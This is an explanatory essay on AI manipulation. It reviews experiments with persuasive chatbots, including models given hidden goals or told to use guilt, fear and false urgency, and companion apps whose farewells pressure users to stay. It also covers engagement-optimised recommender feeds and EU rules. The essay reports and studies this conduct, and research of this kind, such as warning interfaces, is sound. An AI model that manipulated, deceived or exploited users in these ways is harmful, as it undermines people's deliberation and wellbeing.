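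Under Sunstein's definition, whether a chatbot manipulates people by making many claims depends on why more claims are more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, but their data don't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener finds compelling. Both are compatible with deliberation, provided the claims are true. But listeners may instead treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them, in which case a chatbot that produces 37 claims is exploiting a mental shortcut.

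The same researchers suspected that long, rapid messages left people less chance to think of counterarguments. Psychologists have found that opinions formed with little scrutiny tend to fade sooner, so the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders', but it didn't. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. So little of either effect remained that the comparison is weak evidence of how carefully people had thought.

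A trial with American voters produced similar results. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the team that ran the trial also ran experiments in Canada and Poland, and found that its chatbots persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

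### Manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues looked for manipulation more directly, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group read cards that favoured one side. A second talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was given a hidden goal but told not to deceive, and a third talked to the same model when it was told to use manipulative tactics. The researchers then measured changes in belief and invited people to act, for instance by donating part of their bonus.

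In the policy conversations, another AI system checked each reply for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% from the model given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed policy beliefs at about the same rate, and both did so more often than the cards. In finance and health, the explicit instructions made the model more effective on some measures but not others. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change of belief, while vilifying a group and sowing doubt about the user's surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, so they are only suggestive.

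Counting tactics is an imperfect measure of manipulation in Sunstein's sense. An appeal to fear may be apt if the danger is real, as with a warning about smoking. A chatbot could also send the subscriber twenty false claims without adding to the count, as long as none of them was a false promise or used another listed tactic.

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, provide real examples of the guilt-laden plea. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps. An AI system played the user, chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. The researchers classed 37.4% of five apps' replies to the goodbye as emotional manipulation, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. They found none in the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish.

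The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. When the chatbot replied with a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. They stayed for 42 seconds if it replied, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The most effective reply was a teaser, in which the chatbot said it had one more thing to say before they went. People then stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the neutral farewell.

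Curiosity explained much of the teaser's effect, but neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Anger led people to send more messages without staying longer. Three quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply said again that they were leaving. Someone who types "You can't stop me" can still decide for themselves, so extra time on an app is poor evidence that a message undermined anyone's deliberation. Guilt might matter more to users who have long been attached to a companion, an attachment that a 15-minute session can't reproduce.

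Smith and colleagues tested whether pointing out manipulative tactics protects people from them. Their 488 participants sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labelled suspect replies, and users could open a label to see the wording at issue, the name of the tactic and the motive it might serve. Participants without the interface moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with it moved 3.3 points, 78% less.

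The labels were unusually reliable because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels hardly agreed with theirs. A protective interface for ordinary chatbots would have to overcome that problem.

### Measuring deliberation

None of these experiments measured deliberation itself. The nearest evidence comes from what participants wrote and from how they rated the conversation.

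| Study | Main measures | Nearest evidence about deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Change of opinion; number and accuracy of claims | Facts persuaded better than other strategies |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Change of opinion; donations; number and accuracy of claims | Ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people learned |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Change of belief; commitments to act; frequency of eight tactics | Tactics presumed to threaten reasoning |
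| De Freitas and colleagues | Time, messages and words after a goodbye | Replies showing whether people still meant to leave |
| Smith and colleagues | Change of belief; trust in the chatbot | Replies showing whether people disputed the advice |

People's sense of having learned a lot from a chatbot is poor evidence that they were well informed. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that this feeling was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Written replies are better evidence of whether people thought about the advice. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from the people who saw the warnings. Users argued with the substance of the advice in 28% of the messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in 5%. In about 40% they went along without resistance, and people who did so more often tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal.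 But going along doesn't show that someone has failed to think, and people who were already inclined to agree had less reason to argue.

Researchers could test deliberation more directly by asking people what they understood. The subscriber who has weighed her choice should know what the annual plan costs and what she would lose by cancelling. Researchers could also vary the quality of the arguments while keeping the number fixed. If weak arguments changed people's opinions as much as strong ones, people would not be weighing them. The finding that true and false claims persuade about equally well is weaker evidence that people aren't deliberating, because someone can examine a plausible falsehood carefully and still believe it.

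Another useful experiment would keep the claims the same and vary the opportunity to consider them. Half the participants might get ten minutes and a search engine before giving their final opinion. If the chatbot had less effect on them, the original conversation probably left too little room for thought. Slowing the AI to human speed came close to this test, but it also cut the number of claims by two thirds, so it can't separate the effect of pace from the effect of content. Even a perfect measure of deliberation wouldn't settle how much is enough before voting or signing up for a month of Spanish lessons.

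### Running the betrayal test

Sunstein's rough test for manipulation is whether people would feel justifiably betrayed once they learned the full context. Experimenters are well placed to apply it because they know exactly how they influenced participants and usually have to tell them afterwards.

Smith and colleagues came close when, at the end of their study, they told all participants that the chatbot had used manipulative tactics and what its hidden goal was, then asked them to rate its advice again on a seven-point scale. Among those who had seen no warnings, the average accuracy rating fell from 4.9 to 3.9, and the average bias rating rose from 4.3 to 5.3. Their willingness to act on the advice fell less, from 4.2 to 3.6. People who had seen the warnings started with a lower opinion of the advice, and their accuracy and bias ratings changed less.

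This is some evidence that people thought worse of the influence once they understood it. But rating advice as biased is different from feeling used, and the announcement contained the word "manipulative". People might also resent an honest persuader if an experimenter revealed its aims in the same tone.

A fuller version of the test would therefore include a chatbot that used only accurate, relevant facts, and would describe both chatbots' methods in neutral terms. Participants would see their own transcript and learn the chatbot's purpose, which claims were false and why it chose particular appeals. They would then say whether they had had a fair chance to decide, and could change their decision. In the subscription case, the woman would probably not mind this explanation if the chatbot had given her accurate facts. If she learned that half of its twenty claims were invented, she would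 have good reason to feel betrayed, and if she then cancelled, the false claims had probably kept her subscribed. Political experiments could do the same by sending people the fact-checkers' verdicts on the claims they heard and asking for their opinion again.

Resentment alone would not establish manipulation, because Sunstein requires the resentment to be justified. People can also fail to resent what they should. De Freitas and colleagues showed each of 1,137 adults one of the companions' farewells and asked how they would react to the app. The guilt-laden plea made participants more willing to abandon the app and warn others about it. The teaser did neither, although participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye and it had kept users longest in the earlier experiment. Participants never learned whether the chatbot had anything more to say. If it had nothing, anyone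 who stayed to hear more was tricked, and a fair test would require telling participants that before asking how they felt.

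## Recommender systems, intention and the law

A recommender system selects and ranks what each user of a service sees. Unlike a chatbot, it usually writes nothing itself, and most of the posts it selects come from people who were not trying to manipulate the reader. Sunstein nevertheless puts one first in a list of puzzle cases in his 2025 book. In his example, a platform's AI learns which videos each person is most likely to click on, whether they concern tennis, immigration or the latest conspiracy theory. It then builds a personal feed to maximise engagement, measured by activity such as clicks, viewing time and replies. Some users, including many teenagers, seem to become addicted. Whether this is manipulation depends partly on what the software measures and partly on whether manipulation requires someone to intend the effects.

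### How a feed learns

Suppose a man opens a video app. For each video it could show him, the software predicts how long he will watch and whether he will like it or comment, based on what he and other users have done before. It combines these predictions into a score and plays the highest-scoring video first. It then records what he does and uses that record to help train the next round of predictions. If he watches a street fight to the end, he will probably see more fights. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system at Twitter. In April 2023, that system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting a post, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

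Viewing time does not show whether a user was glad to see a video. Forty seconds spent watching a fight looks the same in the data as forty seconds spent watching a cookery lesson the user had been hoping to find. Clicks and pauses take almost no thought, so they tend to reflect fast, automatic System 1 thinking. People express considered preferences through slower and rarer acts, such as answering a survey or pressing a "do not recommend" button, and platforms have far less data of that kind.

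Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of the problem. They assume that the platform sincerely wants its users to benefit but can observe only their behaviour. A user views one item after another, and four quantities govern the visit:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the user's considered self.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
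- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to impulse, so that the user goes on to the next one without thinking about leaving. The authors call this "moreishness", as with potato chips.

A visit has two phases. At first the user still wants to be there and gains *v* − *W* per item, for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then the considered self has had enough, but the user carries on for as long as each item triggers the impulse. This lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average and costs *W* each time. Adding the phases together gives:

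Expected items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In this example, *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and the platform makes its content increasingly moreish without changing anything else.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
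| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement rises by 80% while the benefit falls by 80%. In the last row, a visit would run to 14 items and leave the user 4 units worse off, so the user stays away. The platform sees engagement grow steadily until the user suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

The platform could also have reached eight items per visit by offering content that stays interesting for longer. With *p* = 0 and *q* = 0.875, visits last eight items and the net benefit is 8 instead of 2. The platform can't tell from the length of visits alone which of these it has done. Moreish content can also benefit users, up to a point, if the items that appeal to impulse are more valuable too.

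The model assumes that people sometimes continue without deliberating, so it can't show how often this happens. In the model, the considered self correctly estimates before each visit how much time it will lose, then decides whether to go. Someone who opens an app knowing that twenty minutes will turn into forty has deliberated about the visit but not about the last twenty minutes. Sunstein's definition does not specify whether to test the choice to open the app or the choice to stay on it.

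### Evidence from three studies

In January 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, in an experiment reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). The software left out some of the friends' posts that contained a positive word for one set of users, and some that contained a negative word for another. For control groups, it left out a similar proportion of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand.

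These users could not weigh an influence they knew nothing about, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that a feed can affect people without engaging their deliberation. But the effect was tiny, and counting words is a crude way to measure mood. Sunstein's definition also concerns choices, and the only choices the study measured were what people posted. Consent was also weak, because Facebook relied on the data policy that users accept when they join. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, warned in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent.

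Milli and colleagues looked for a gap between what holds people's attention and what they say they want. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about the opposing political side, by 0.17.

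When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like these, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the platform for longer. Bypassed deliberation would explain why people spent more time on a feed whose political tweets they valued less, but the researchers did not observe anyone deciding what to read. The audit is therefore better evidence of dissatisfaction or regret than of bypassed deliberation. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally.

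The researchers then re-ranked the tweets by what each person said they wanted. Anger fell, but hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same, and most of the hostility that disappeared had been aimed at the reader's own side. People may therefore be no more fair-minded in their considered preferences than in what they click on. This isn't a problem under Sunstein's definition, which measures deliberation by the chooser's own standards.

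The "product trap" that Sunstein discusses in his 2025 book comes from a third study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, using real financial incentives. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to deactivate their own accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. Yet they would have paid $24 on average to have the accounts of all participating students at their university deactivated, including their own. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave. Students who join a deactivation study may dislike social media more than most, and only about half of those who began the surveys took part. When asked about map apps, however, users on average wanted them to exist.

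Sunstein told the American Academy of Sciences and Letters that companies can manipulate people into buying things just to avoid being left out. His 2016 definition does not seem to support this. A student who reasons that if she alone left TikTok, she would miss what all her friends are talking about has weighed the choice, perhaps correctly. Bursztyn and colleagues stress that people can be trapped in this way even if they are fully rational and have no trouble with self-control. Their study shows social pressure, and the most common reason students gave for staying was fear of missing out.

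Companies can increase that pressure on purpose. iPhones, for example, show messages from Android users in green bubbles, which makes it obvious who doesn't own one. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, favour regulating features that make life worse for non-users. The argument for such regulation does not depend on calling these features manipulative.

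### When nobody chose the tactic

Sunstein's 2016 account requires an intentional manipulator, but software can learn a manipulative tactic that nobody chose. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a recommender that steers people into a long video series. Viewers keep watching because they have already put in so many hours, which is the sunk cost fallacy. The engineers set only the goal of increasing engagement, and the software learned that long series achieve it.

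Sunstein could answer that the company does intend an influence, because it built the feed to keep people watching. On this reading, manipulation requires the company to intend the extra viewing but not the particular tactic. That seems right for viewing time, but it doesn't cover side effects. For example, Twitter's feed could make users think worse of their political opponents without anyone at the company intending it.

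Another option is to drop the requirement, as El-Sayed and colleagues did in their definition for generative AI. Carroll and colleagues worry that a definition without it would cover too much. A system that tries actions at random might once do something covert, harmful and rewarding, and it seems odd to call that accident manipulation. Even a plain list of the newest posts might leave people too upset to think if a frightening one happened to come first.

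A defender of the requirement could instead deny that the video series is manipulation, on the grounds that software has no purposes of its own, and could call the series a product defect, like faulty brakes. But then the series would be manipulation if an employee had thought of it and not if the software had found it, even though viewers would lose the same evenings for the same reason. Companies would also have an incentive not to find out why their feeds work.

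Carroll and colleagues keep the word "intent" but use it in a looser sense. They say a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's mind and does not excuse its designers. One test they discuss is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. If viewers stopped caring about finishing series, a recommender trained on engagement would soon stop promoting them, whereas one that had promoted them by accident might continue. Researchers do not agree on how to measure this kind of intent, and outsiders can seldom examine the systems closely enough to try.

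The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks the fault in manipulation is carelessness. In his view, manipulators want their influence to work but do not care whether it shows the other person any reason to go along with it. Carroll and colleagues cite a related view from the philosopher Marcia Baron (not the psychologist Jonathan Baron), who holds that manipulation requires only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. A company that knows its feed exploits sunk costs, and does not change it because its metrics are good, fits both descriptions.

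Klenk's account is also broad. It would cover a film composer who cares only whether the audience cries, though few people would call the score manipulative in any important sense. The well-meaning platform in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues is a harder case, because it cares about its users but misreads them. Its mistake is innocent at first, but the platform becomes careless if it still treats viewing time as proof of satisfaction after surveys show that people regret what they watch. Still, Klenk's account suits feeds best, because it doesn't attribute purposes to software and holds people responsible for what they could have checked. It also combines well with Sunstein's definition, which in these cases describes what went wrong for the user but not who is to blame.

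### Four dimensions of AI manipulation

Intent is one of four dimensions that Carroll and colleagues use to compare ideas of AI manipulation, along with incentives, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it, but engineers can change incentives before any harm occurs. Some platforms are considering training their systems on long-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues note that this would give the systems more opportunity to change people's habits gradually.

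Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, a view close to the covert-influence account. It is hard to say how much people must know about a feed before its influence is no longer covert. Most TikTok users realise that software picks their videos, but hardly any could explain why it picked a particular one.

To judge whether a recommender system has harmed a user, researchers need a baseline. If they compare the user with their earlier self, a news feed that keeps someone well informed might count as harmful because it changed them. If they instead estimate how the user would have changed without the system, they have to decide whether "without the system" means with a chronological feed, a rival's app or no app at all.

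Carroll and colleagues cite Sunstein for the legal point that rules against manipulation are scattered across many areas of law, and deliberation is not one of their four dimensions. But their suggestion that a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and have the recommender take the answer into account, fits his definition well.

### Rules against manipulation

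Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, argues that both followers of Kant and people who care mainly about welfare should accept a moral right not to be manipulated. But Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, warns that a legal right is more difficult because it could be vague and forbid too much. He advises lawmakers to begin with the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time.

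In Conversations with Tyler's *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), Sunstein compared the idea to the right to privacy, which was new around 1900 and which lawyers later developed in more detail. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, objected that hidden terms are already fraud. Sunstein replied that if a term is there but hard to find, the seller has manipulated the customer without committing fraud.

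Lawmakers can ban hidden fees without a theory of deliberation, but such a ban would do little about feeds. An engagement-based feed takes people's time openly, a few minutes at a time, and many users like much of what they see. Sunstein told the American Academy of Sciences and Letters that disclosure and social norms may be a better response than law to algorithms that exploit individual weaknesses to sell things, though he did not rule law out.

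The European Union already has a general ban in Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary. "Appreciably" plays a similar role to Sunstein's "sufficiently", but his definition does not require harm.

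The words "or the effect" seem to cover tactics that nobody intended, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. But the word "purposefully" suggests that intention is required. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines apply that word to techniques that are designed to influence people or "objectively aim" to do so, while incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban under certain conditions. The recommender that promotes long video series could arguably fall under the ban, because it promotes them reliably and they keep people watching. But a regulator would also have to show significant harm, and losing a few evenings to videos probably wouldn't be enough.

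The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission adopted its guidelines two days later, but they are not binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which left the ban in force. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that it delayed some requirements, simplified others for smaller organisations and expanded the restrictions on harmful uses such as intimate deepfakes. A ban on "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

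The EU is also working on consumer rules that come closer to Sunstein's advice. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (November 2026) described a draft that would prohibit ten specific manipulative designs. Two days later, EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reported that the new rules were meant to give people the same protection online as offline.

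### Choice Engines

Sunstein also thinks AI could help people make better choices. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues for "Choice Engines", AI tools that the law might authorise or require. They would supply missing information and counteract biases, including the tendency to make choices that harm one's future self, while leaving people free to choose. The examples in *AI, Reducing Internalities and Externalities* (Sunstein, 2024) include cars and appliances. A Choice Engine might ask a car buyer what she cares about, add up fuel, insurance and repairs over ten years, and show her that a car with a higher price would cost less overall.

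This kind of information helps her deliberate, so providing it is the opposite of manipulation in Sunstein's sense. She might still accept the top suggestion without reading further, which may be enough thought for a toaster but probably not for a car. Sunstein warns that self-interested companies could use Choice Engines to exploit people's ignorance and biases, and he calls for legal safeguards.

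Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the greatest danger of Choice Engines is that they will work. The case for free choice that Sunstein takes from Mill and Hayek is weaker if a machine can identify what is best for people more accurately than they can, though the argument from dignity would still hold.

To respect its users, a company that builds a Choice Engine must also find out what they want on reflection. If it trains the engine on clicks and completed purchases, the engine will have the same flaw as the video feed and may recommend the cars that people buy on impulse.
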